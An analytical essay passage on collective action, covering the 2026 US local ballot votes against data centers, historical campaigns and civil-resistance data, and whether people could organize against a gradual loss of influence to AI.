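Nine of the 40 results against data centers were only advisory. All four rezoning votes were in Wilmington, Ohio, and concerned a single $6 billion project. The 41 measures were spread across ten states but concentrated in Ohio, which had 21, and Illinois, which had seven.

Ohio's 11 bans passed with an average of about 73 percent of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voters also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project (Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Cave City's mayor, who had objected to a moratorium, lost to a councilman who had voted for it.

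But 40 out of 41 is probably higher than the share of all American towns that would vote for limits. More than half of the measures were citizens' initiatives, and people start petitions where they expect support. Many other efforts never reached a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several from the spring. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. The clerk of Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition because it left out legal descriptions of the land. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not force a vote on a tax incentive.

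### Two measures in detail

Voters in Ottawa, Kansas, approved a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The city had signed a contract in December 2024 to sell land to a developer, Lightfield Energy, for a 300-acre project. Residents formed Ottawa United in May 2026 and gathered enough signatures to put the ban before the city commission or the voters. The commission did nothing, so two residents sued, and in October a judge ordered a vote. O'Shea Becker reports in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban* that 71.85 percent voted for the ban.

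The ordinance affects only later proposals, because the city had already ended the contract for the Lightfield project after the developer failed to submit the required agreements. For ten years the commission cannot repeal the ban by itself, although voters can. Smaller data centers remain legal. Jessica Christopher, who wrote the ordinance, suggested that Ottawa and two nearby towns could each take a 25-megawatt data center, so she was partly objecting to one town carrying the whole burden.

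Harwood, a town of about 940 people, voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large project. The council had rezoned 320 acres in September 2025 for a $3 billion data center that a Texas company, Applied Digital, is now building. Greenwood (2026) points out that the measure would not have affected that data center, so her headline, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, is a little misleading.

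Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign, had collected 91 signatures in three days, more than twice the 40 he needed. His side won only 14 more votes than it had signatures. The mayor and the regional chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure, and a councilman warned that Applied Digital might take its site and the tax revenue out of the city. The town had also changed the measure's wording, and Swartz told reporters that, given the language on the ballot, "even I would've voted no" (The Straits Times' *US midterms*).

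The tax money may have mattered most. The mayor expected the data center to bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026), which relays reporting by Fortune. That is about $1,750 per resident. Harwood's voters were going to live beside the data center whatever happened, so they had reason to protect the income.

### Reconciling the counts

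*Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, counts 45 measures on November 3 ballots, 44 of which went against data centers. Much like Ballotpedia, it includes bans, zoning votes, agreements with developers and advisory questions, so the four extra measures are more likely to be local questions that Ballotpedia missed or combined than a different kind of vote. Harwood is the only exception in both counts.

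Other sources counted different things. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cited "at least 33" places from Redbud's tracker, which was still collecting results. The Washington Post counted at least 38 jurisdictions, and one jurisdiction can hold several votes. Ruddock gave the number of states as thirteen, perhaps because she linked to a list that covers the whole year.

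By November 13, 2026, Ballotpedia had counted 47 measures decided that year, 41 on November 3 and six earlier, and voters had favored limits in 46 of them (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). On December 1, Clarksville approved two measures that let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, 2026), which brought the count to 46 of 49 for limits. The Clarksville votes were about financing, so a defeat would not by itself have stopped construction.

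Hollis, Maine, was to vote on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote a week later on whether to ban data centers that need 25 megawatts or more. More than 700 residents had signed the Mandan petition after Stark Power proposed a $3.4 billion project (Bismarck Source, *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban*, 2026). Unlike Harwood's project, Mandan's had no city approval and construction had not begun, so a ban could still stop it.

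### Were opponents outspent 100 to 1?

After the election, Mother Jones reprinted Mahoney's article, which included a claim that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide. The article attributes the figure to Data Center Resistance, a group that campaigned for the limits, but gives no totals for either side and no method. It also does not explain whether the industry's share includes the much larger sums that AI investors spent on candidates for state and national office. If it does, the ratio is meaningless as a comparison of spending on the ballot measures.

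It is plausible that opponents were outspent. Swartz paid for his campaign in Harwood himself, and an unidentified political committee spent heavily to support Cave City's mayor. But a ratio of 100 to 1 can arise because one side spent almost nothing. If residents spent an average of $1,000 on each of the 41 measures, 100 times as much would be $4.1 million, or $100,000 a measure. Testing the figure would require the spending reports for each contest. Until somebody adds them up, it is safe to say only that the opponents often had little money and usually won.

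### What the polls measure

| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Published May 13, 2026 | Most Americans had concerns about data center construction in their area |
| Heatmap | August 2026 | 75% opposed data center development in their community |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | 72% of voters would oppose a new data center in their community |
| Bowling Green State University | October 2026 | 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction |
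| NBC News exit poll | November 3, 2026 | 76% of voters would oppose a new data center in their community |

The poll results are close to the 77 percent of ballots cast against data centers on November 3, so the towns that voted may have had fairly typical opinions. But four of the five polls asked about people's own communities, and someone can oppose a data center nearby and still want the country to build more. The Ohio poll, reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), is better evidence of opposition to data centers in general.

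Opposition to data centers can be wide without deciding elections. In the NBC poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. Head Topics reports the same percentage from an election-day poll and says the issue ranked last of the five in the survey, behind issues such as the cost of living and government corruption. The question combined AI with data centers, so the result doesn't show which of the two worried people.

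### How a diffuse issue became many local ones

The overall effects of AI are spread over hundreds of millions of people, none of whom can do much about them alone. A data center brings noise, traffic and demand for water to a few thousand people who can see the site and know who else lives near it. In Olson's terms, a latent group becomes many smaller groups, some small enough for neighbours to notice who comes to a meeting.

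Organizing also takes less work locally. The Harwood petition needed 40 signatures, while a campaign to ban large data centers throughout Ohio needed 413,487 and did not qualify for the 2026 ballot. Californians used the initiative process to cut their own taxes in 1978, but the process is easier to use in a town than in a large state.

A single vote also counts for more in a small electorate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of being decisive is 10 divided by the number of voters. If a resident would pay $1,000 to keep a data center out, her vote is worth about $23 to her in an electorate of 430 and a quarter of a cent in one of four million. Most of the November votes were too lopsided for that assumption to hold, but people deciding in the spring whether to carry a petition could not have known that.

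Olson would also have expected developers to fight hard, since each has far more at stake than any resident. Applied Digital announced a lease worth about $5 billion over 15 years for its Harwood site. A company like that can pay for a whole campaign, including advertising, and still profit. But it cannot vote, and in most towns the residents' own losses were probably large enough to bring them to the polls.

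Free riding between towns was a smaller problem than it is in a national campaign, because people in one town could not keep a data center out by leaving the work to people in another. If anything, a ban next door gave them more reason to act, since the developer might come to them instead. Ruddock reports that some Ohio communities voted for limits in advance after seeing what happened to their neighbours. Bans were therefore strategic complements, as the sit-ins of 1960 seem to have been.

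Electricity bills fit this account less well. A utility spreads its costs over all its customers, so residents of a town that rejects a data center may still pay more if the same utility serves one in the next county. Higher bills nevertheless help campaigners, because voters can blame this diffuse cost on a particular building.

### What the industry offers

A data center can be worth a lot of money to a small community. In December 2026, Callaway County in Missouri approved a partial tax break for Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, which will make payments to local services in place of some taxes. Crusoe put the value at almost $100 million over 25 years, and the county's analysis gave higher figures, including nearly half a billion dollars for public schools (KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026)). The gap between these estimates is a reason to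 be careful with both. The head of the local electric cooperative also expected rates to rise less with the data center than without it, because a large customer can share the system's costs.

The Ohio Chamber of Commerce estimated that data centers added $9.1 billion to the state's economy and supported 69,600 jobs in 2025, including construction jobs. Far fewer people work in a data center once it is built. Applied Digital hopes to employ 200 people in Harwood, which is a lot for a town of 940 but only one job for every $15 million invested. States also give up tax revenue to attract data centers. Texas's sales tax exemption is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to research Ruddock cites.

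The industry argues more broadly that people and businesses want the computing. National Law Review told developers after the election that demand remained strong and that voters had mostly set conditions on size, power and timing. Many of the limits allow some building. A ban on data centers above 25 megawatts, for example, still permits an ordinary one, though critics doubt that the threshold has a clear technical basis.

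If demand for data centers is strong, each town has a reason to accept a project that its neighbour refuses. Harwood's mayor said that if he had not signed the non-disclosure agreement, the project would almost certainly have gone to Fargo and Harwood would have received no tax from it. A town that expects to hear the noise even if a neighbour hosts the project may see little reason to turn down the money. Towns could avoid this competition by bargaining together, but that is difficult when a developer talks to each of them in secret.

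### How much a local ban can stop

Opponents of SOPA had to block a bill at only one of several stages, while people who oppose data centers in general have to win almost everywhere. If a developer has possible sites in 20 towns, and each town independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will accept.

A town that rejects data centers may still get one nearby. Nearly 71 percent of voters in Boulder City, Nevada, rejected data centers on a large area of city land. But a developer that had proposed one there had also asked the federal Bureau of Land Management to let it replace a planned solar project with a data center on nearby federal land. The bureau agreed in June 2026 without a new environmental review. An appeals board halted the approval in September, and the bureau has to review it again, according to an opinion article from KVNF.

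Local votes are most effective at stopping projects that still need approval. Under the doctrine of *vested rights*, a developer who already has valid approval, or has begun building in reliance on it, can often finish under the old rules. The details depend on state law, which may also limit what a town can ban or put to a vote. In Cave City, the developer sued over the moratorium.

State action could stop many more data centers. In September 2026, Texas's governor told regulators to halt data center permits. He then lost his seat to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium. The governors-elect of Ohio, Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to impose restrictions hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. Some of that capacity would move to other states, but finding new land and power takes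 time, so the restrictions could slow construction even if they do not reduce it much in the end.

Neither kind of restriction gives the public much say over AI itself. A company that builds in Callaway County instead of Ottawa still decides what to run on its computers. Slower construction might strengthen the companies that already have capacity, since the National Law Review expects existing sites to face less competition and charge higher rents. Residents mostly asked for lower bills, less noise and a say in what gets built near them. The votes could give them some of those things, but nobody on the ballot in Ottawa or Harwood raised the question of who should control AI.

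## What the groups that organized had in common

Residents who opposed a data center usually had to sign a petition and vote, as did Californians who supported Proposition 13. Supporters of the Montgomery bus boycott had to get to work without the bus for a year. All three campaigns won, so no single level of effort explains success. The table compares them with other cases, and the last three cases listed are failures. Many of the entries are rough judgements, and the stake and dues for unions come from the earlier worked example.

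| Case | People with a shared interest | Stake for each | One act | Selective incentives | Existing organization | Could others see who took part? | Definite decision | Opponents | Outcome | Did the organization last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions in right-to-work states | 4.5 million covered workers | About $9,200 a year | Dues of about $1,000 a year | Insurance, colleagues' respect | Union branches | Often | Each new contract | Employers | Over four in five pay, but few workers have contracts | Yes, though smaller |
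| AARP | 38 million members | Pensions and health coverage | $15–20 a year | Insurance, discounts | AARP's own services | No | None in particular | Vary by issue | A permanent lobby | Yes |
| Irrigators of Valencia | Thousands | A crop | Waiting for a turn to take water | Fines, neighbours' opinion | Canal communities | Yes | None | None outside the group | Orderly sharing of water | Yes, for centuries |
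| Montgomery bus boycott | 17,000 regular riders | Equal treatment on the buses | A long walk | Neighbours' opinion | Churches, Women's Political Council | Yes | Seating rules, then a court case | City government | A court desegregated the buses | Yes, and a wider network of ministers grew from it |
| Proposition 13 | Millions of homeowners | Roughly $1,200–2,000 a year | A signature and a vote | Hardly any | Homeowners' associations | Not when voting | Vote in June 1978 | Large companies | Won | Yes, as a taxpayers' association |
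| SOPA and PIPA | Millions of internet users | Some favourite websites | A few minutes online | None | Wikipedia, Reddit, campaign groups | Hardly | Senate vote planned for January 2012 | Film studios, record companies | Congress shelved the bills | Only as small groups |
| Data center votes | One town at a time | Noise, water, electricity bills | A signature and a vote | Few | Some, but many groups were new | At meetings | Local ballot measures | Developers | 40 of 41 results favoured limits | Too early to tell |
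| Fishers of Mawelle | About 300 | A share of the catch | Not adding a net | None that limited new nets | Village rules on turns | Yes | None | Fishers who wanted more nets | Far too many nets | The turns did, the limit did not |
| EU copyright directive | Millions of internet users | Some favourite websites | A few minutes online, or a march | None | German Wikipedia, Google | At marches | Votes in 2018 and 2019 | Publishers, musicians | Lost by 348 votes to 274 | Unclear |
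| US sugar consumers | 330 million | About $9 a year | A letter to Congress | None | None of their own | No | None they could vote on | Growers and processors | The program survives | It never formed |

Group size explains little here, since 300 fishers failed and millions of homeowners succeeded. How much each person had at stake explains more, but not everything. Opponents of SOPA and of the EU directive had similar stakes, but only SOPA's opponents won.

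### The recurring conditions

In every group that succeeded, members either gave up very little by taking part or faced a personal reward or penalty that helped offset what they gave up. Neither was true in Mawelle, where a family that refrained from adding a net gave up a chance to nearly double its income, and nobody penalized families that added one. This pattern nearly restates the participation condition, so it doesn't explain why some groups meet that condition and others do not.

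Most of the successful groups formed among people whom churches, homeowners' associations or popular websites had already brought together for other reasons. This partly explains their success, because a campaign could reach those people easily. Sugar consumers have no such organization. Some data center opponents had none either, but neighbours in a small town can find one another within weeks.

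People also need to notice a loss and connect it with somebody's decision. Sugar consumers get no signal of such a loss, but a homeowner received a tax bill, a bus rider had to give up her seat, and a resident could see the bulldozers. Internet users would not have noticed SOPA until it took effect, so Wikipedia showed them a black page in advance.

Campaigns that relied on brief bursts of effort all tried to influence a specific decision with a set date. People knew when to act and did not have to commit indefinitely. Unions, AARP and the irrigators don't need such a date because their rewards and penalties recur every month or season. Sugar consumers and the fishers of Mawelle had neither a date nor recurring incentives.

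Decision-makers must also have a reason to give way. Voters in California could change the law themselves, and members of Congress feared angry constituents. In Montgomery, a court forced the change that the boycotters lacked the power to force themselves. The campaign against the EU directive met most of the other conditions but probably not this one, since many members of the European Parliament owe their seats to a party list. It also came close to winning, so luck may have played a part in its defeat.

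Visibility mattered mainly where taking part required sacrifice. Neighbours could see who rode the bus in Montgomery and who took water out of turn in Valencia. The secret ballot did not hurt Proposition 13, because voting took little effort.

### Two routes and how long their results lasted

Most of these groups succeeded in one of two ways. In the campaigns over Proposition 13, SOPA and the data center votes, a very large number of people each did something small to influence a single decision. In Montgomery, Valencia and the unions, members of an existing community made sacrifices for months or years. AARP fits neither pattern, because it pays for its lobbying by selling services.

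Even when most participants had to do very little, the groups still needed a few people who did a great deal. Volunteers carried the petitions for Proposition 13, and people on small technology sites argued about the copyright bills for more than a year before Wikipedia's blackout.

A victory that took little effort seems to last longer when it is harder to reverse. Proposition 13 is part of California's constitution, and its main limits have survived for 48 years. The defeat of SOPA kept site blocking off the agenda in Congress for 13 years before new bills appeared. The net neutrality rules of 2015, which also followed an online campaign, lasted less than three years before a new majority on the commission voted to repeal them.

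The data center votes may be easy to get around. In November 2026, shortly after the elections, a bill to speed up infrastructure permits had passed the Senate and was awaiting a House vote. NRDC, an environmental group critical of the bill, argues in *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* that it would weaken state and community power over such projects and that it contains many of the industry's main requests. The group concedes that the bill would protect households from paying for some of the grid upgrades that data centers require. The industry had a lobby in Washington ready for the next decision, while most of the towns' campaigns had been about one site.

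The route that required more of participants more often left them able to act together again. Unions bargain over one contract after another, and the ministers' network that grew out of the Montgomery bus boycott had affiliates in many of the cities that saw sit-ins in 1960. But the communities that support this kind of organizing take years to build, so a campaign cannot create one in time for a vote next month. The Proposition 13 campaign combined the two routes, since it gave rise to a permanent association that has defended the measure ever since.

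### Cases chosen because they happened

All these comparisons have a serious weakness, which is that people who share a grievance but never meet to discuss it leave few records. The Montgomery boycott and the SOPA blackout are famous because people did organize. Even the failures in the table are unusual in being documented. The campaign against the EU directive was large enough to make the news, and an anthropologist happened to live in Mawelle. Sugar consumers did nothing, but government auditors calculated their losses.

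Studying only the groups that organized can make an ordinary feature look like a cause. Suppose 1,000 groups have a grievance, and 900 of them have a church or club to build on. If 18 of those 900 mobilize and 2 of the other 100 do, the rate is 2 percent in both cases. Someone who studied only the 20 groups that mobilized would find that 90 percent had an existing organization and might conclude that it was the key to their success.

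A few of the studies described earlier avoid this mistake. Andrews and Biggs compared cities that had sit-ins with cities that did not, and McAdam compared volunteers who went to Mississippi with applicants who withdrew. Their results support the view that organizations and personal ties matter, but each study covers a single movement. There is no comparable evidence for most of the other conditions.

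### Mass campaigns since 1900

The best-known attempt at a systematic sample is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of the campaigns sought to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth found the nonviolent ones in earlier research, checked them against other sources and asked experts what was missing. They took most of the violent campaigns from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result.

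By this measure, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth argued that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and that violence against them is more likely to turn a government's supporters against it. An expanded count in Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) gave almost the same result. Among 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded outright.

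Both success rates are probably too high. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that they could not include nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed at the start, and called this the study's major limitation. The requirement of 1,000 deaths must also have left out many armed groups that failed early. The comparison depends on which kind of failure is missing more often. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, argues that failed nonviolent campaigns are, because violence attracts attention even when it fails. He cites Fabrice Lehoucq, who listed 13 South American campaigns that he thought the data had missed. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth agreed that some cases were missing but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria.

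To erase the simple gap between 53 and 26 percent, there would have to be about 100 unrecorded nonviolent campaigns that failed for every 100 nonviolent campaigns in the data. But the simple gap ignores other differences, such as how repressive the government was. Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book included eight statistical models that allowed for such differences, and Dworschak reran them. The advantage of nonviolence was statistically insignificant in three, and in a fourth, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign usually made it insignificant. That fourth model also held the number of participants constant, which removes one of the main ways nonviolence is supposed to help. Without that control, the advantage was more robust to missing failures, though other unmeasured differences could still explain it. Dworschak concluded that the evidence is inconclusive.

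### The 3.5 percent figure

In 2013 Chenoweth used the same data to propose that no government had survived once 3.5 percent of its population took part in a campaign's largest event, which became known as the *3.5% rule*. This built on earlier work by the political scientist Mark Lichbach, who suggested that 5 percent could topple a government but that free riding would keep any opposition from growing larger than that. Chenoweth counted only the people at the largest event, usually a demonstration, and not everyone who joined the campaign, according to Commons Library, an online collection for activists.

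The 3.5 percent rule has at least one clear exception. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) reports that a movement in Bahrain failed after more than 6 percent of the population had joined it. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent, so the figure is not a minimum either. Large crowds may also partly result from a campaign's strength, since people are more willing to join once a government looks likely to fall. If so, getting the same number of people onto the streets by other means might achieve much less. Chenoweth has warned that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once campaigners deliberately aim for it.

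American activists have done so anyway. In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people. The Connector's 2026 commentary *Why the 3.5% Rule is the Wrong Metric for The Defiance* puts turnout at the "No Kings" protests against President Trump at 5 million in June 2025, perhaps 7 million that October and a claimed 8 million the following March. It argues that organizers in Minnesota achieved more against federal immigration agents with far fewer people because they had built up their ability to organize. One state is thin evidence, but the argument is consistent with the fact that campaigns lasted longer when they grew out of existing communities.

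### Why campaigns now succeed less often

Nonviolent campaigns have become more common and less successful. According to Chenoweth, 96 began between 2010 and 2019, compared with 60 in the previous decade. Their success rate reached 65 percent in the 1990s but was below 34 percent after 2010. The rate for violent campaigns fell to 8 percent. In *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, Chenoweth and Shay date the start of the decline for nonviolent campaigns to 2001. The Ash Center at Harvard, which houses Chenoweth's research group, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90 percent of cases since 2010. That figure covers a narrower set of movements and may count partial successes as defeats, so it does not necessarily contradict the 34 percent.

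Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements than on the possibility that governments have become better at dividing and discrediting their opponents. The average campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s and 1.3 percent after 2010. Recent movements have also relied heavily on demonstrations and neglected general strikes and mass civil disobedience, which disrupt a government more but usually demand more of participants.

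Some of the decline may come from better records. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn about events that once went unreported. If most of the newly visible campaigns are small ones that failed, the measured success rate would fall even if campaigns were as effective as before.

### What the data can say about people who never mobilized

The campaigns in this dataset are strong evidence against the idea that very large groups never act. In a country of ten million, the average peak participation in 1990s campaigns would be 270,000 people, many of them at risk of arrest or worse. Some of them may have had selective incentives, such as the fun of a festive event, which only those who turn up can enjoy. In Krugman's interview *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, Chenoweth mentions research showing that festive events draw more people to protests, partly by making them less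 afraid.

The data cannot show how often a shared grievance leads to a campaign, because every campaign on the list already had recognizable leaders and a series of public actions. Each had therefore got past the stage at which Olson expected large groups to fail. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2016), a set of slides for the project published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, states that the project does not explain why campaigns emerge. If 1,000 discontented populations produced 100 campaigns and 51 of them won, the campaigns' success rate would be 51 percent, but only about 5 percent of the populations would have got what they wanted.

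The list also leaves out campaigns for social and economic reform, including the American civil rights movement. None of the cases in the table would qualify, because none tried to bring down a government or win independence. A better test of Olson's argument would start with the grievance, for example by listing every large data center proposed in a given year and recording where residents organized, where they tried and failed, and where they did not try.

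## Could people organize against losing influence to AI?

A gradual loss of influence to AI is the kind of grievance Olson expected people to suffer in silence, because almost everyone would share it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how it might happen. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people in order to run. A firm has to pay its workers, who spend the money on things people want. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has reason to educate them and keep their consent. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey orders.

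AI that did this work better or more cheaply would weaken those reasons. About 60 percent of American GDP now pays for human labour, and in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, that share drifts toward zero. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would resemble a *rentier state*, which lives on oil or similar revenue and needs little from its citizens. People might still vote and might even be richer than today, but their wishes would count for less. This could happen without any AI system rebelling. *Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them there.

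Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would rescue people from another. People who lose their wages and live on government support, for example, would depend on a government that no longer depends on them. But the comparison with oil states does not prove that citizens must lose out. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so people who already have strong rights may be able to keep them.

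Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave resistance out of their hypothesis. In his view, they describe only the feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who attacked threshing machines two decades later. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry to organize in its defence.

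The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, but they say much more about the obstacles than about how people might overcome them. Even if people resist, though, they may not succeed. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. His examples make some revolt seem likely, but they do not explain when enough people would find it worthwhile to join one.

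### Delegating to AI and campaigning for limits

People would face two collective action problems. One is that each person, firm or state gains by handing work and decisions to AI, while the resulting loss of influence falls on everyone. Suppose that each of 300 million people gains $500 a year by delegating to AI, and that each person who does so costs the population a total of $1,000 in lost influence. Someone who doesn't delegate gives up $500 to save herself about three-millionths of a dollar. So everyone delegates and ends up $500 worse off.

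Many people already use AI reluctantly. According to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 48 percent of the British public would rather avoid AI-based technologies altogether, but people expect to use them anyway. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42 percent of the 2,055 British adults in a later survey deliberately limit their use. Their main reasons were privacy and security, which are private benefits, so this is not much evidence that people will limit their use for the common good.

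Others seem to enjoy delegating. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that a user might come away with distorted beliefs or hand over personal judgments and decisions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got more approval than average. Although the study concerns people's control over their own lives, not their influence over governments, it suggests that many users would not experience delegation as a loss.

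Firms and states also have to worry about rivals. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that does not, and a government may fear that its army will fall behind another country's. Some governments would keep people in charge if they were sure that the others would too. They face an assurance game, and reliable inspections might be enough to reassure them. Other governments would hand control to AI even then, and only penalties would stop them.

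Common rules could solve the delegation problem, because nobody who held back would lose out to a rival who didn't. The second problem is that winning such rules is also a collective good, so each citizen can leave the campaigning to others.

### Why severity is not enough

Suppose an American would lose $100,000 if AI took away most people's influence, and her help raises a campaign's chance of preventing this by one in 100 million. Her help is worth a tenth of a cent to her. If she expected to lose her life, and valued it at $10 million, her help would be worth ten cents. A self-interested person therefore has almost no reason to act, even if she believes the worst forecasts.

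Concern for others changes this, as it does with voting. If she values the outcome at $10 for each of 300 million other people, it is worth $3 billion to her and her help is worth $30. That could justify signing a petition, writing a letter or spending an hour at a meeting. If an American law also protected people in the rest of the world, and she cared about them equally, her help would be worth about $800. But a law in one country might protect nobody abroad, and could send business to places with weaker rules.

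She also has to believe the campaign is right. If she thinks a law has a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm, the $30 shrinks to $6. People who live next to a proposed data center seldom have such doubts about the noise. AI may also bring new medicines and higher incomes, so somebody who cares a lot about strangers could decide to campaign for the other side.

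### Which losses people notice and act on

The successful groups in earlier cases could usually see what they were losing. Someone who has lost a job to AI can see that too, but nothing like a tax bill would show people a general loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues think economic growth could hide it. They propose measuring, for example, AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Published figures might do for AI what the watermaster's annual report did for the Los Angeles groundwater basins, but people would first have to agree on what to measure.

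Most people already say they want limits on AI. King's College London found that 66 percent of the British public favoured close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed innovation. Euronews (2026) reported that seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of job losses. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That figure appears in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety.

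The same essay describes a trial by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. Researchers randomly assigned 11 arguments about the harms of AI to 3,467 British adults and measured how willing people were to act after reading them. On an index that ran up to 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores appear to be relative to one another, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers would act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. People were also more willing to act against harms that were already happening and harms to people they felt responsible for.

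By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is encouraging for campaigners, but the participants had already agreed to take part in a study, which presented them with the petition, while a campaign first has to find people and get their attention.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested messages on 1,063 people. Like the previous test, it found that existential risk moved people least. The two tests agree less about what works, and in this one jobs and children moved people most. Trippenbach and colleagues came from advocacy and campaign organizations, so they had a practical interest in the answer but no obvious reason to favour one result.

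People also don't necessarily act on their fears. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that, in other research by Social Change Lab, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. It also cites a Seismic Foundation survey in which job loss ranked second among people's concerns, behind AI replacing human relationships, yet both came well below environmental harm in the trial of willingness to act.

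The obvious strategy is to organize around local harms and connect them to the loss of influence to AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* observes that climate campaigners made a global problem tangible by linking it to local ones such as traffic pollution. Cutting traffic reduces both local pollution and carbon emissions, but a quiet data center with its own clean power supply could still run the AI that replaces people. Jobs would be a better link, because a rule that kept people in important roles would protect both their wages and some of their influence.

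### Organizations, decisions and borders

A June 2025 article by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence called protests over AI "disparate and localized". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. The essay on extinction risk contrasts this with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which drew more than 1,800 signatures. The turnout in London was small for such a large cause, though the comparison exaggerates the difference because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march.

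People who might oppose a loss of influence already belong to unions, churches, professional associations and parents' groups. These groups could recruit their members together, as Montgomery's churches did, and reward them with the respect of people they know. Unions have the most direct interest, but they would lose members and dues as AI replaced the workers they represent, so they would need to act before that happened.

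A boycott of AI is harder to organize than a boycott of buses. Euronews reports that "QuitGPT", a proposed boycott of OpenAI's ChatGPT, surged in popularity after the company signed a deal with the US Department of War in February 2026. Neighbours cannot easily see who still uses ChatGPT. Users can also switch easily to a competitor, which may punish OpenAI but does not reduce people's reliance on AI.

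The loss of influence would also come through thousands of separate choices by companies and agencies, with no single decision to oppose. Campaigners can still oppose specific decisions. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that tied federal broadband money to a ten-year halt on enforcing state AI laws. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties had opposed it, along with child-safety groups and musicians.

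This was a major defeat for the industry, but it does not show that a latent group can organize. State officials were defending their own powers, and they already had staff and access to Congress. The senators were also rejecting an obstacle to state laws, which is easier than agreeing on a law that limits AI. As with the copyright bills, the losing side soon tried another approach. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

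AI companies and their investors have the large individual stakes that Olson thought would bring people into politics. The essay reports that a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had $125 million. Matching that would take about 42 cents from each of 300 million Americans. Few people would miss the money, but someone would have to persuade them to give it.

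AI companies do not all have the same interests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave $20 million to Public First Action to counter that super PAC, and has argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. A firm may prefer rules that also bind its rivals over holding back alone, and one large donor can pay for a campaign that the public would not fund. The donor also influences the campaign's demands, and the rules it prefers may not be the ones that protect everyone else.

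The effect of the campaign money in 2026 is hard to determine. Counting how many of a super PAC's candidates won is not enough, because donors often back candidates who are likely to win anyway.

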